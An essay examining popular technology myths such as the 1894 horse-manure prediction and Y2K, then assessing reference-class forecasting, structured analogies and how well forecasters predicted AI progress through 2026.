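In the most elaborate of these stories, *The Times* of London predicted in 1894 that horse manure would bury the city's streets nine feet deep within fifty years. The earliest known source is *The Great Horse-Manure Crisis of 1894*, a 2004 article by the historian Stephen Davies for the Foundation for Economic Education. Davies attributed the prediction to "one writer" in *The Times* but gave no name and no date beyond the year. He also wrote that an international planning conference in New York in 1898 broke up after three days instead of ten because nobody could solve the problem.

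The details soon changed. By January 2005, Sawyer's *The Great Horse Manure Crisis of 1894* seems to have moved the conference to 1894. Access Magazine attributes the estimate to *The Times* and changes the deadline to 1950, 56 years after 1894. The Hoover Institution prints Davies's paraphrase in quotation marks, as if it came from the newspaper. In the University of Bath's *Horse manure will bury London 9 feet deep by 1950* (2017), the paraphrase has become a headline.

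The Attic of Gallimaufry's *Crisis of 1894* (2020), a page on a personal website, found no sign of the panic before 2004. A planning meeting apparently took place, but no known record shows that it ended in despair over manure. *The Impossible Battle against Fake News* (Bardi, 2018) reports that Rose Wild of *The Times* has denied that the headline ever existed.

Horse manure was a real problem. 99% Invisible's *The Big Crapple* has withdrawn its account of the 1894 crisis, but it also reports that New York had at least 150,000 horses by 1880 and that their waste bred flies that spread disease. The city hired an engineer, George Waring, who made owners stable their horses overnight and sent out crews to collect the manure. Cars did not outnumber horses in New York until 1912, so the city was already dealing with the manure before cars removed most of it.

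Davies used the story to show that people who extend a trend into the future make foolish predictions of doom. But if nobody made the prediction, the story isn't evidence of how predictions turn out. By the 1890s, some people were already predicting that motor vehicles would take over much of transport.

Henry Ford's supposed remark that his customers would have asked for "a faster horse" is just as poorly supported. The Henry Ford, the museum that keeps his papers, says in *Henry Ford's Quotations* (2013) that nobody has satisfactorily traced it to him, and that it began to appear only in the early twenty-first century. In a message titled *Quote attributed to Henry Ford about customers wanting a faster horse* (2011), the quotation researcher O'Toole dates the first attribution to Ford to 2001, more than fifty years after his death. Five years later, his great-grandson William Clay Ford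 Jr. repeated the remark as genuine.

The idea behind the "faster horses" remark attributed to Ford is older than its connection with him. In 1930, a biologist wrote that breeding faster horses had not produced the steam locomotive. sayingsnquotes' *Misattributed & disputed quotes*, a less reliable source, traces the connection with Ford to 1999, when John McNeece, a cruise-ship designer, speculated about what Ford's customers might have wanted. If that is right, his guess was being quoted as Ford's words within about two years. People use the remark to argue that customers can't imagine a new technology. They may be right, but the remark would be only Ford's opinion even if he had made it.

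The third item is the claim that Thomas Watson of IBM said in 1943 that there was a world market for about five computers. In the post *Our Daily Bleg*, Shapiro, the editor of a dictionary of quotations, gives a 1981 book of mistaken predictions as the earliest known record of the claim. IBM thinks the story comes from a shareholders' meeting in April 1953, where Thomas Watson Jr. described a sales trip for one model, the IBM 701. The company had taken its plans to about 20 possible customers, expecting five orders, and got 18.

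IBM has a reason to prefer this explanation, but it does account for the number five. A little of the original lesson still holds, because IBM did underestimate demand, though only for one very large machine, and it had corrected its estimate by the end of the trip.

The British scientist Douglas Hartree is a better example of the same lesson. According to a recollection reproduced in *Three digital computers*, he said in 1951 that three machines then under construction could do all the calculations the country would ever need. Hartree used to tell the story at his own expense. So an expert did badly underestimate computers, even if it wasn't Watson. These three items can't supply an error rate either, because they are well known partly for being false.

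### How the errors get in

The psychologist Frederic Bartlett described how stories change as people retell them in his 1932 book *Remembering*. He had English readers retell an unfamiliar Native American story, either several times from memory or in a chain where each person read only the previous person's version. The story became shorter and more conventional. People dropped details that made little sense to them and replaced others with familiar ones, such as changing canoes to boats. In 1999 the psychologists Erik Bergman and Henry Roediger repeated the experiment in which the same person recalls the story several times, and also found that distortions grew over the months.

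The manure story changed partly in this way. Later writers dropped "one writer", the detail that made the claim look weak. But they also added things, such as quotation marks and a headline, and they had sources available, unlike people recalling a story in a laboratory. Bartlett's results therefore explain only part of the change. Much of the rest happened because writers copied one another without looking for the original.

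People also attach stories to famous names. The Henry Ford museum says people often credit Ford with a remark simply because it is about business success or innovation. A view about customers is more persuasive coming from Ford than from a letter-writer because his company's success seems to prove it.

Once people know how something turned out, they also tend to think it was easier to foresee. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a little-known nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some of them how it had ended and asked how likely they would have thought each outcome if they hadn't known. They rated the outcome they had been told as more likely than people who hadn't been told rated it. This hindsight makes Kodak's managers in 1975 look blind, although their objections to the camera were reasonable, and it can make the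 money spent on Y2K look wasted.

Many stories also give only one cause. Christensen and Raynor wrote that the big Chicago meatpackers disrupted local slaughterhouses by shipping beef in refrigerated railcars. Two people who had written books on the industry gave King and Baatartogtokh a longer list of causes: the army's demand for beef in the Civil War, the growth of the railroads, the savings from working at a large scale, and towns that wanted smelly slaughterhouses gone. Other causes were common in the 77 cases. Changes in the advantages of size mattered in at least 40 percent of them. In at least 30 percent, so many newcomers entered the market that some were likely to find a better business model than the established companies did. Simple stories are probably easier to remember and repeat, but the study didn't test whether people leave out the other causes for that reason.

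Business teachers and speakers choose stories for a purpose, and a case with four causes makes a less useful lesson than a case with one. But they sometimes choose evidence that doesn't suit them. Christensen helped write a teaching case about a startup with an idea for a camera as thin as a credit card. Its managers hoped the big camera companies would ignore the product, as his theory predicts, but one company noticed it, brought out something better and drove the startup from the market.

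Few readers check these stories. In his article about manure, Davies complained that prophets of doom rely on the fact that "their audience will not check the record of such predictions". In the same article, he repeated Bill Gates's supposed claim that 64 kilobytes of memory is enough for anyone. The figure usually quoted is 640 kilobytes, and Shapiro calls the quotation "undoubtedly apocryphal".

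People correcting a story can also go too far. Bardi writes that nobody ever made the manure prediction in *The Times* "nor anywhere else", which no search could establish. The Attic of Gallimaufry was more careful at first and allowed that the newspaper might have printed something similar. But a note added in 2025 says that Davies's 2004 article "manufactured" the crisis. Davies may have invented it or repeated something he had heard.

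### Scoring the four stories

The table shows whether each of the four kinds of error appears in the popular version of each story and in a common correction of it. The entries are judgments, and "partly" means either that the error is small or that the claim is true of some cases but not others.

| Story | Wrong fact | Wrong cause | Missing part that changes the lesson | Likeness to AI that fails |
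|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Kodak** ignored the digital camera | Yes: it sold digital cameras for years | Partly: it did protect film, but cameras earned too little to replace it | Yes: leading the US market did not save it | For most companies: AI does not replace what they sell |
| Correction: Kodak was not slow, but its cameras were not good enough | Partly: it held back some projects, and its consumer cameras sold well | Partly: even good cameras earned little | Yes: Fujifilm survived on other businesses | For most companies, for the same reason |
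| The **Luddites** hated machines and lost to progress | Yes: the Midlands knitters spared ordinary frames | Partly: soldiers and Parliament helped defeat them | Yes: ordinary wages took decades to rise | Partly: most workers can now vote |
| Correction: they only wanted fair terms | Partly: the Yorkshire croppers wanted the machines gone | Partly: the machines themselves threatened the croppers' trade | Partly: the knitters' terms included objections to hiring women | Partly: fair terms help only if the job survives |
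| Cars suddenly made **horses** obsolete | Yes: it took about forty years | Partly: tractors mattered more on farms | Yes: horse numbers grew for most of a century first | Partly: people own property and vote |
| Correction: engines beat horses at everything, but people can do other work | Yes: early tractors could not weed row crops | Partly: horses declined when their work no longer paid for their keep | Yes: the other work must pay enough to live on | Partly: AI may learn the other work too |
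| **Y2K** was a false alarm | Partly: many experts had dropped the worst forecasts by late 1999 | Partly: large critical systems needed the repairs | Yes: unrepaired machines failed in tests | Yes: nobody can test future AI by turning a clock forward |
| Correction: experts prevented a disaster | Partly: some accounts exaggerate the failures | Partly: most small systems needed little repair | Yes: places that did little had few problems | Yes: engineers knew in principle how to fix every Y2K fault |

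Every row of the table has an entry in every column, but adding up the entries would be a mistake, because a strict enough reader can find some fault in almost any short story and the faults differ greatly in importance. The forty years that horses took to disappear matter a great deal to someone forecasting how fast AI will replace workers, but much less to someone who only wants to show that demand for a kind of labor can collapse. Kodak's digital cameras matter to almost everyone who cites the company, because the usual advice is to adopt the new technology, as Kodak did.

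The corrections often take something true of one part of the story and apply it to the whole. Kodak did lose professional photographers to better cameras, and repairs did save some large computer systems. *Learning from the Luddites*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the same mistake when it portrays the Luddites as negotiating for wages, job security and quality "within the new production environment". That fits the knitters in Nottingham but not the croppers in Yorkshire.

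## Do forecasts based on past cases come out better?

Forecasts that draw on several past cases have usually beaten unaided judgment, although the experiments are small and mostly about disputes, investments and films. Since 2021, even people with excellent forecasting records have mostly underestimated AI progress. This may be partly because they relied on past rates, but some forecasters would have done better by following past trends more closely.

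### The pull of a single story

A story can sway a decision through irrelevant details. Gilovich (1981), in *Seeing the past in the present*, asked students what the United States should do about an invented crisis in which an aggressive country threatened a small neighbor. In one version, details such as refugees fleeing in boxcars recalled the Second World War. In another, the refugees fled in small boats, as they had from Vietnam. How the refugees traveled has no bearing on whether to send troops, but students who read the first version recommended more forceful action.

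People who try to think of a past case also tend to come up with an unusual one. In *The least likely of times* (2005), researchers asked some people to recall any instance of an event and others to recall an atypical one, and the two groups recalled equally atypical instances. Only the people asked for any instance then made extreme forecasts of how they would feel about a future event, apparently because the others allowed for how unusual their example was. The study tested forecasts of feelings, not of technology, but someone who thinks of Kodak when a new technology comes up may be making the same mistake.

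Officials have also relied on a single past case. *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) describes how the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery in Eastport, Maine. The agency relied on the British port of Milford Haven, which it considered the most comparable site, and did not look at others. Milford Haven had not been operating long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 a supertanker ran aground near there and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

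### Reference class forecasting

Reference class forecasting uses the record of a whole class of similar cases instead of a single story. The forecaster chooses the class, finds out how all the cases in it turned out, and works out where the new case probably falls among them. The forecaster looks at what is special about the new case only after that, and adjusts the forecast cautiously.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman worked with a team that was designing a school curriculum in Israel. He asked each member how long it would take to prepare a proposal for the education ministry, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the most experienced member how similar teams had done. The man said that about 40 percent had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. He thought this team was probably below average, and the project ended up taking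 eight years.

Here the class is earlier curriculum teams, and the distribution is that 40 percent never finished and the rest took at least seven years. A below-average team would therefore have a more than 40 percent risk of failure and, if it finished, would take more than seven years. The expert knew all this when he forecast 30 months or less. Still, this is a single vivid story, and its figures come from one man's memory.

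A class of past cases has to include the failures as well as the successes. *The Outside View*, a book chapter on forecasting, describes how the trainer of the racehorse Big Brown called it "a foregone conclusion" in 2008 that his horse would win the Triple Crown. To do that, a horse must win three American races within five weeks. Big Brown had already won the first two, but he lost the third. Only eleven horses had won all three in the preceding century, and none in the last thirty years. Those eleven wins are not enough to give a base rate, because a forecaster also needs the number of horses that won the first two races and then lost the third.

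The best-known practical use of such forecasts is in construction. Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish planning researcher, and two colleagues collected the costs of 258 transport projects and reported in 2002 that almost nine in ten had cost more than planned. The average overrun was 28 percent overall, 45 percent for railways and 20 percent for roads. In 2004 the British transport department adopted surcharges for cost estimates based on such figures. A planner willing to accept a one-in-five risk of going over budget had to add 57 percent to the estimate for a railway.

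In 2018, Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui objected that the projects in Flyvbjerg's data were not a representative sample, and that he measured overruns from the estimate at the time of the decision to build, before anyone had settled the details. If a railway then grows from ten stations to fourteen, part of the extra cost pays for the four added stations. Flyvbjerg answered that governments decide on the basis of the early estimate, so that is the one to check. He is right if the purpose is to set a budget, but his figures are then a poor guide to how badly the builders performed.

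The complaint about the sample is harder to answer. Flyvbjerg's team could use only projects with available records. It argued that these were probably better managed than the rest, which would make the true overruns larger than the ones it measured. That is plausible, but it is a guess about the projects left out.

### Structured analogies

Forecasters often have only a few remembered cases to work from, rather than a file of 258. Green and Armstrong designed a method called structured analogies for this situation. An administrator writes a short, neutral description of the new case with a list of possible outcomes, and recruits experts, preferably at least five. Each expert lists as many similar past cases as possible, notes how they resemble and differ from the new one, and rates each one's similarity from 0 to 10. The expert also matches each past case to one of the listed outcomes. The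 administrator then derives the forecast by a fixed rule, usually taking the outcome of the case with the highest rating.

For example, one expert had to predict how a telephone company's hostile takeover bid would end. The expert listed a bank takeover (rated 8), a merger of government agencies (4) and a merger of two facilities (3). The forecast was that the bidder would succeed at about its original price, because that outcome matched the bank takeover.

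Green and Armstrong tested structured analogies on eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute and a quarrel between two countries over a dam. They disguised the conflicts so that experts would not recognize them. Each conflict had three to six possible outcomes, and random guessing would have been right 28 percent of the time. Experts using their own judgment were right 32 percent of the time, and those using structured analogies were right 46 percent of the time. The published version, *Structured analogies for forecasting* (2007), also reports 32 and 46 percent.

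The number of cases an expert could think of made a large difference.

| Analogies the expert listed | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
| None | 34% |
| One | 38% |
| Two or more | 56% |

Experts who had one analogy made forecasts that were hardly more accurate than those of experts who had none. This is the most direct evidence against arguing from a single story, especially since these experts had thought about the differences between the cases, which most people who tell such stories don't do. Accuracy reached 60 percent when experts had two or more analogies and direct experience of the closest one, but that figure comes from only 23 forecasts.

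The experts also did worse when they chose an outcome that did not fit their own analogies. They were right in a quarter of these 22 forecasts, while the rule would have been right in 45 percent.

There are several reasons to be cautious about these results. Eight conflicts is a small sample, and in one of them, the nurses' dispute, unaided experts did better, by 73 percent to 57. Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to the methods at random. People who can think of several similar cases may know more or try harder, so the table does not prove that the extra cases caused the extra accuracy. Having several cases to choose from seems to have helped, but pooling them did not. When Green and Armstrong counted all 210 analogies as votes on the outcomes, accuracy was only about 40 percent.

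Past cases may not be the best aid for this kind of problem. INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* mentions an earlier study by Green in which role-playing a conflict reduced errors by 47 percent. Structured analogies reduced them by 21 percent compared with unaided judgment. It also reports that experts' confidence was no guide to accuracy. Forecasts they were very sure of were right 28 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for those they were unsure of.

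### Investors and films

In *Robust analogizing and the outside view* (2012), Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer studied private-equity investors, who buy and sell companies. They found that forming a reference class worked better than relying on a few analogies the investor already knew.

Their second study was about film revenue. According to McKinsey Quarterly, film executives tend to build a detailed case from the script, stars and budget, and look at comparable films only after they have formed an impression. Lovallo and his colleagues tried a mixture of the two methods, which uses a large set of past cases but gives more weight to those most like the new one.

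Suppose three earlier films made $100 million, $40 million and $20 million, and are rated 6, 3 and 1 for similarity to a new film. The plain average is $53 million. Weighting by similarity gives a forecast of (6 × 100 + 3 × 40 + 1 × 20) ÷ 10, or $74 million. An executive who thought only of the most similar film would expect $100 million. The weighted method did well against existing methods, but it depends on honest ratings, because an executive who wants to make the film can rate the hits as more similar.

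### When past cases help

These methods suit railways well because many have been built, their costs are on record, and much the same kinds of planners, contractors and politicians will produce the next one. Films are similar. If a class has only a handful of members, the forecaster cannot tell a usual outcome from a lucky one. If nobody recorded the failures, the rate will be wrong however many cases there are.

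It is harder to know whether a new case comes from the same process as the old ones. A railway built by robots might not overrun like earlier railways, and a planner could not work out from past overruns how much to adjust the forecast.

A careful procedure cannot make up for badly chosen cases. Green and Armstrong later applied structured analogies to what they called the "global warming alarm movement", looking for similar alarms in the past. The statistician Andrew Gelman liked the general approach but, in *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles* (2013), called the execution "disturbingly flawed". Searching for past "alarms" favors warnings that failed, as searching for past "panics" would.

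AI forecasters also often extend past trends. They project future scores on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems, from its past scores. They don't need to compare AI with other technologies to do this, but they do have to assume that the rate of improvement will continue.

### The 2022 tournament

The largest test of long-range forecasts about AI began in June 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or disease. Others were superforecasters, people with a proven record in earlier forecasting contests. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer, and the institute scored the forecasts on those questions in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

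Four of the questions were about how well AI would do on tests. The table gives the average probability each group had assigned to what happened, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
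| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Events that a well-calibrated forecaster rates at 2.3 percent happen about one time in 43, so one such surprise proves little. Here all four results were surprises in the same direction, but they were not four separate tests because the same improvements in language models led to all of them.

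An earlier contest gave the same result. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes how the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of benchmark scores between 2021 and 2023. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most. By the second year, machine-learning researchers were better calibrated, but the superforecasters' predictions were still too low. Steinhardt and the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did better than both groups.

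Over all 38 questions in the tournament, superforecasters and specialists had nearly identical scores, and both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. Superforecasters overestimated progress in some technologies, so a general habit of expecting too little change cannot explain the pattern of their errors. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, when it cost $7.50, and they expected machines to capture 32 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. The specialists were even more optimistic on both.

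Individuals in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about rare events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of people's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to slightly beat the "no change" rule but not the trend rule.

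These scores are little help in judging who is right about the larger dangers. The institute found almost no correlation between how accurate people were on the short-term questions and how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100.

### Forecasts scored in 2025 and 2026

Forecasters who expected fast progress did better, at least on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* evaluates predictions from 421 people about where AI would be at the end of that year. Half of them expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, was 40 percent, and the best AI score was 40.7 percent. The median forecast was slightly too high for a programming benchmark (88 percent, against an actual 80.9) and much too low for a cybersecurity benchmark (62 percent, against 82).

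The forecasters were less accurate about revenue, which they underestimated. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined revenue of $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. But they overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem.

Since 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has also run a regular panel of specialists, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025 the median specialist expected the best AI to solve 33 percent of the problems on a hard programming benchmark by the end of 2030, according to *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A model from OpenAI reached 33 percent shortly after the survey closed. The miss looks enormous partly because the score came from only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out. The new model had solved five,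 and earlier models had solved three between them.

In spring 2026 the panel forecast how long a software task AI could complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of the year, with length measured by the time a human expert would take. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from specialists and 3.5 hours from superforecasters. Before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

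By then, superforecasters no longer expected slower AI progress than specialists did. They expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, while specialists expected this by 2030.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares these groups with company leaders and with his own forecasts. When Todd argued in March 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a real possibility, readers accused him of believing the companies' hype. Yet he expected AI to score only 32 percent on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94 percent that September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, which carry a prize of a million dollars each. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one of them in September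 2026.

Some forecasts have instead expected progress too early. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described AI taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent within about two years. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), by two of the scenario's writers, found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75 percent. At 75 percent, something the scenario places a year away takes 16 months. By Todd's account, what company leaders promised in six months also took longer than that in many cases, with a range of six to eighteen months. Both errors are much smaller than predicting progress in mathematics decades too late.

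### Did past rates cause the misses?

Todd thinks past rates misled him. AI began to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace would last. His forecasts were often halfway between the old pace and the new one. If a score had been rising by 8 points a year and then began rising by 16, a halfway forecast would be 12 a year, and it would fall another 4 points behind every year that the faster pace continued. Moving a forecast back toward the long-run average is good practice when a recent burst may be luck, but it fails when something in the process has changed.

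Other forecasters went wrong by paying too little attention to the record. Epoch AI read the reasons people gave for their low cybersecurity forecasts and found that many had not extended the existing trend, but had just said the test looked hard. Many also made a mistake about incentives rather than base rates, because they thought companies would avoid reporting high scores to escape the scrutiny that a model good at hacking invites.

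The revenue forecasts were too low partly because the survey gave forecasters a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was partly out of date. The true figure was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters also assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, as it had been doing. Revenue grew almost fivefold, so even tripling the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion, far below the actual $30.4 billion.

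Both habits also appeared in the 2022 tournament, in arguments for low forecasts of spending on the largest AI training runs. Some participants extended a past trend, saying that costs had been stable at around $10 million for several years. Others refused to extend one, saying that current growth could not last.

Todd also misread the shape of the trend. Benchmark scores tend to multiply early on, so going from 2 to 4 percent takes about as much progress as going from 10 to 20. If a score rises from 2 to 4 percent in six months, a forecaster who extends that rise by adding 2 points every six months will expect 10 percent after another eighteen months, while one who extends it by doubling the score every six months will expect 32 percent.

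People who reason from the details of AI also made these errors. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* records that in early 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, gave a 16 percent chance that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025. He thought it unlikely, though his figure was seven times the superforecasters' and nearly twice the specialists'.

Reliance on past rates is therefore one of several possible explanations for the gap between the superforecasters and the specialists. To test it, researchers would have to randomly assign some forecasters to start from past cases and others to start from the details of AI, then score both groups on the same questions. None of these contests did that. The superforecasters and specialists differed in what they knew about AI as well as in how they made forecasts, and either difference could explain the gap.

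Forecasters have also done well on some questions about AI by using past rates. Most of them, including Todd, expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and as of October 2026 there was none.

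## Does a base rate built from these stories survive correction?

A base rate built from these stories does not survive correction. With only two cases, correcting the stories moves the estimate from 25 percent to as much as 75 percent, depending on what counts as a true alarm. Larger collections of cases give narrower ranges, but their results depend just as much on definitions, and people disagree about whether AI belongs with the cases in them.

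### Two alarms and three answers

The Luddites and Y2K can be put in one class, "alarms about a new technology". In the popular versions, neither alarm was true, because the Luddites feared machines that made everyone richer and the experts feared a bug that did nothing. Two false alarms don't show that the next one has no chance of being true, just as two tails in a row don't show that a coin has no heads.

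Statisticians often use a formula called the rule of succession for such small samples:

estimate = (true alarms + 1) ÷ (all alarms + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession adds one imaginary true alarm and one imaginary false alarm to the real ones. If neither of two real alarms was true, the estimated chance that the next one is true is (0 + 1) ÷ (2 + 2), or 25 percent.

The formula comes from a uniform prior, which means that before seeing any cases, the forecaster treats every rate of true alarms from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. The cases then make some rates more likely than others. If one alarm in ten is true, the chance that two alarms are both false is 81 percent. If half are true, the chance is 25 percent, and if nine in ten are true, it is 1 percent. Averaging these three rates, with 81, 25 and 1 as weights, gives about 20 percent. Doing the same for every rate between 0 and 100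 percent gives exactly 25 percent.

Correcting the stories could change how a forecaster codes them. The croppers were right that shearing frames would destroy their trade, so the Luddites could count as a true alarm. Large organizations had software that would have failed without repairs, so Y2K could count as a real danger that people averted.

| Coding | True alarms | Estimate for the next alarm | 95 percent range for the true rate |
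|---|---|---|---|
| Both popular versions | 0 of 2 | 25% | 1% to 71% |
| Luddites right about their trades | 1 of 2 | 50% | 9% to 91% |
| Y2K a real danger as well | 2 of 2 | 75% | 29% to 99% |

The last column shows that two cases are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The true rate could still be 70 percent under the most dismissive coding, or 30 percent under the most alarmist coding.

The estimate also depends heavily on the prior. Suppose a forecaster starts by believing that one alarm in twenty is true, and holds this belief as firmly as if it came from twenty past cases. The three estimates are then 1 in 22, 2 in 22 and 3 in 22, or about 5, 9 and 14 percent. Two forecasters may therefore agree completely about the Luddites and Y2K but report 25 percent and 5 percent because they started with different priors.

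### What counts as a true alarm?

Both corrected codings are defensible, but so are others, because "was the alarm true?" can mean several things.

| Question | Luddites | Y2K | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the harm come to the people who gave the warning? | Yes, for the croppers | Mostly no | 50% |
| Was the whole country worse off fifty years later? | No | No, to judge by the first 26 years | 25% |
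| Would serious harm have come if nobody had acted? | Yes, for the croppers | Yes, for large critical systems | 75% |

A person deciding whether to train as a translator should care about the harm to particular workers, while a finance minister planning for the 2070s should care more about the country as a whole. Someone deciding whether to pay for safety work needs to know what would happen without it. Because of the prevention paradox, a rate based on what happened after the work could be far too low.

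The forecaster also has to decide what counts as one case. She could count the Luddites as three alarms, one for each trade, and Y2K as three more, about large systems, small systems and embedded chips. If the croppers, the Lancashire weavers and the large organizations were right and the rest were wrong, three of the six alarms were true. The estimate is again 50 percent, but the range shrinks from 9–91 percent to 18–82 percent without any new evidence. The six alarms come from only two episodes, so they should not count as six independent cases.

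Neither the Y2K story nor the Luddite story fits the class very well. The Y2K bug was a fault in old programs, and the Nottingham knitters broke a kind of machine that was more than two centuries old.

### Larger collections of alarms

A bigger sample helps with some of this. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* reviews a book in which the sociologist Allan Mazur examined 31 public controversies over the health risks of technology between 1948 and 1971. An earlier researcher had chosen the cases. With about thirty years of further evidence, Mazur found that 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not. The rule of succession gives a 58 percent chance that the next such warning is valid, with a range of about 41 to 74 percent. This estimate is far more informative than one based on two stories, and it contradicts the idea that alarms about technology are nearly always false.

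But most of these warnings were about things such as pesticides and drugs, whose effects scientists could test on animals or look for in patients. Somebody had also judged each warning important enough to include. The 58 percent may not apply even to health warnings today, let alone to warnings about AI.

Another collection shows how much the number of false alarms depends on the definition. Hansen and Tickner gathered 88 cases that other writers had called false alarms or overregulation for *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a European Environment Agency chapter. They counted a case as a "regulatory false positive" only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave high confidence that the risk did not exist. Just four cases qualified. One was the 1976 American swine flu campaign, in which the government vaccinated about 40 million people against an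 epidemic that never came.

About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real risks, and the evidence on another third was still uncertain. Most of the others didn't meet the definition of a false alarm for other reasons. For example, the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism was a false alarm in the ordinary sense, and it led many British parents to refuse the vaccine. Hansen and Tickner exclude it because no regulator restricted the vaccine.

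The rule of succession gives a true-alarm rate of about 33 percent for this collection if only the confirmed risks count as true, and 94 percent if everything except the four false positives does. Neither number is a fair rate for alarms in general, because the researchers began with cases that somebody had already called false. Their count therefore doesn't support their conclusion that false positives are "few and far between."

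According to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, the agency found no false positives strong enough to include in its first report on early warnings, but it listed Y2K as a possible case to examine later.

### The reference class problem

Any case belongs to many classes, and the classes can have different base rates. In the invented ferry example from the start, thirty of forty companies that faced a new bridge closed within ten years. Suppose ten of the forty mainly carried freight, and only two of those closed. For a forty-first company that mainly carries freight, the estimated chance of closing is 75 percent based on all the ferry companies and 20 percent based on the freight companies alone. The narrower class seems better, but if the forecaster also matches on the company's debts, its boats and the height of the bridge, soon only one past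 case is left, or none.

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007), Alan Hájek argues that it arises for all the main theories of probability, not only those that define probability by counting cases. Someone who treats a probability as a degree of belief still has to decide which facts about the company to base it on. Hájek suggests that probabilities are always relative to a description. On this view, the company has one chance of closing given that it runs ferries and another given that it also carries freight, but no single chance of closing. This removes the puzzle about which number is the true one, but the owner still has to choose which one to use when deciding whether to sell.

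*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can minimize the problem for people who make many forecasts at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case. An insurer with a million customers can try different ways of grouping them and see which predicts claims best. Nobody can do this for the arrival of advanced AI, because it will happen only once.

People on the forum LessWrong call arguments over which reference class to use "reference class tennis", because each side answers the other's class with a different one. In one exchange, a critic of the outside view, which predicts from similar past cases, said it works well for estimating how long Christmas shopping will take, when a dozen past cases differ from the new one no more than they differ from each other. For events twenty years away, the critic argued, picking one class out of a hundred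 amounts to assuming the conclusion. A defender pointed to old fears that coal or food would run out. The details seemed to support those fears, the defender said, but people who looked only at earlier twenty-year periods would have correctly expected economies to keep growing by 2 or 3 percent a year. The critic suspected the defender of picking convenient examples and asked what the same method would have predicted about nuclear weapons or the moon landing.

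The defender has a point about growth, because economists can measure it in much the same way over many periods. Alarms about technology are much less alike, and the Luddites and Y2K differ from each other at least as much as either differs from AI.

In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, tries to end the confusion by dropping the term. He complains that people use "outside view" for everything from real reference classes to a feeling that an idea sounds like science fiction, and that the good record of reference classes makes the other methods look respectable. He guesses that only about a fifth of uses involve a reference class. He describes an analogy as a reference class held to lower standards, with fewer cases and weaker similarities. By that definition, the 25 percent figure for the Luddites and Y2K is an analogy, even though it was calculated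 with a formula.

One reviewer of Kokotajlo's post thought banning the term went too far and people could instead ask each other what they meant by it. Another still found it useful to distinguish arguments based on patterns from those based on mechanisms. Asking people what they mean seems enough, provided that anyone who quotes a base rate also lists the cases behind it and explains how they were chosen.

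### Which class does AI belong to?

The best-known answer is *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by Arvind Narayanan, who leads a Princeton team that evaluates AI agents, and Sayash Kapoor. They group AI with electricity and the internet, and reject the view of it as a separate species. They expect AI's large economic effects to take decades, because inventing a method, turning it into products and getting people to use them are separate steps, each with its own speed limit. They describe this as their median expectation and give no probabilities.

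Economists call technologies such as electricity "general-purpose technologies". According to *AI and the Economy* (2026), they have three features: many industries can use them, they keep improving, and they make other inventions more useful. AI has all three, but a machine that could replace every worker would too. Having these features therefore does not show that AI will affect people the way electricity did.

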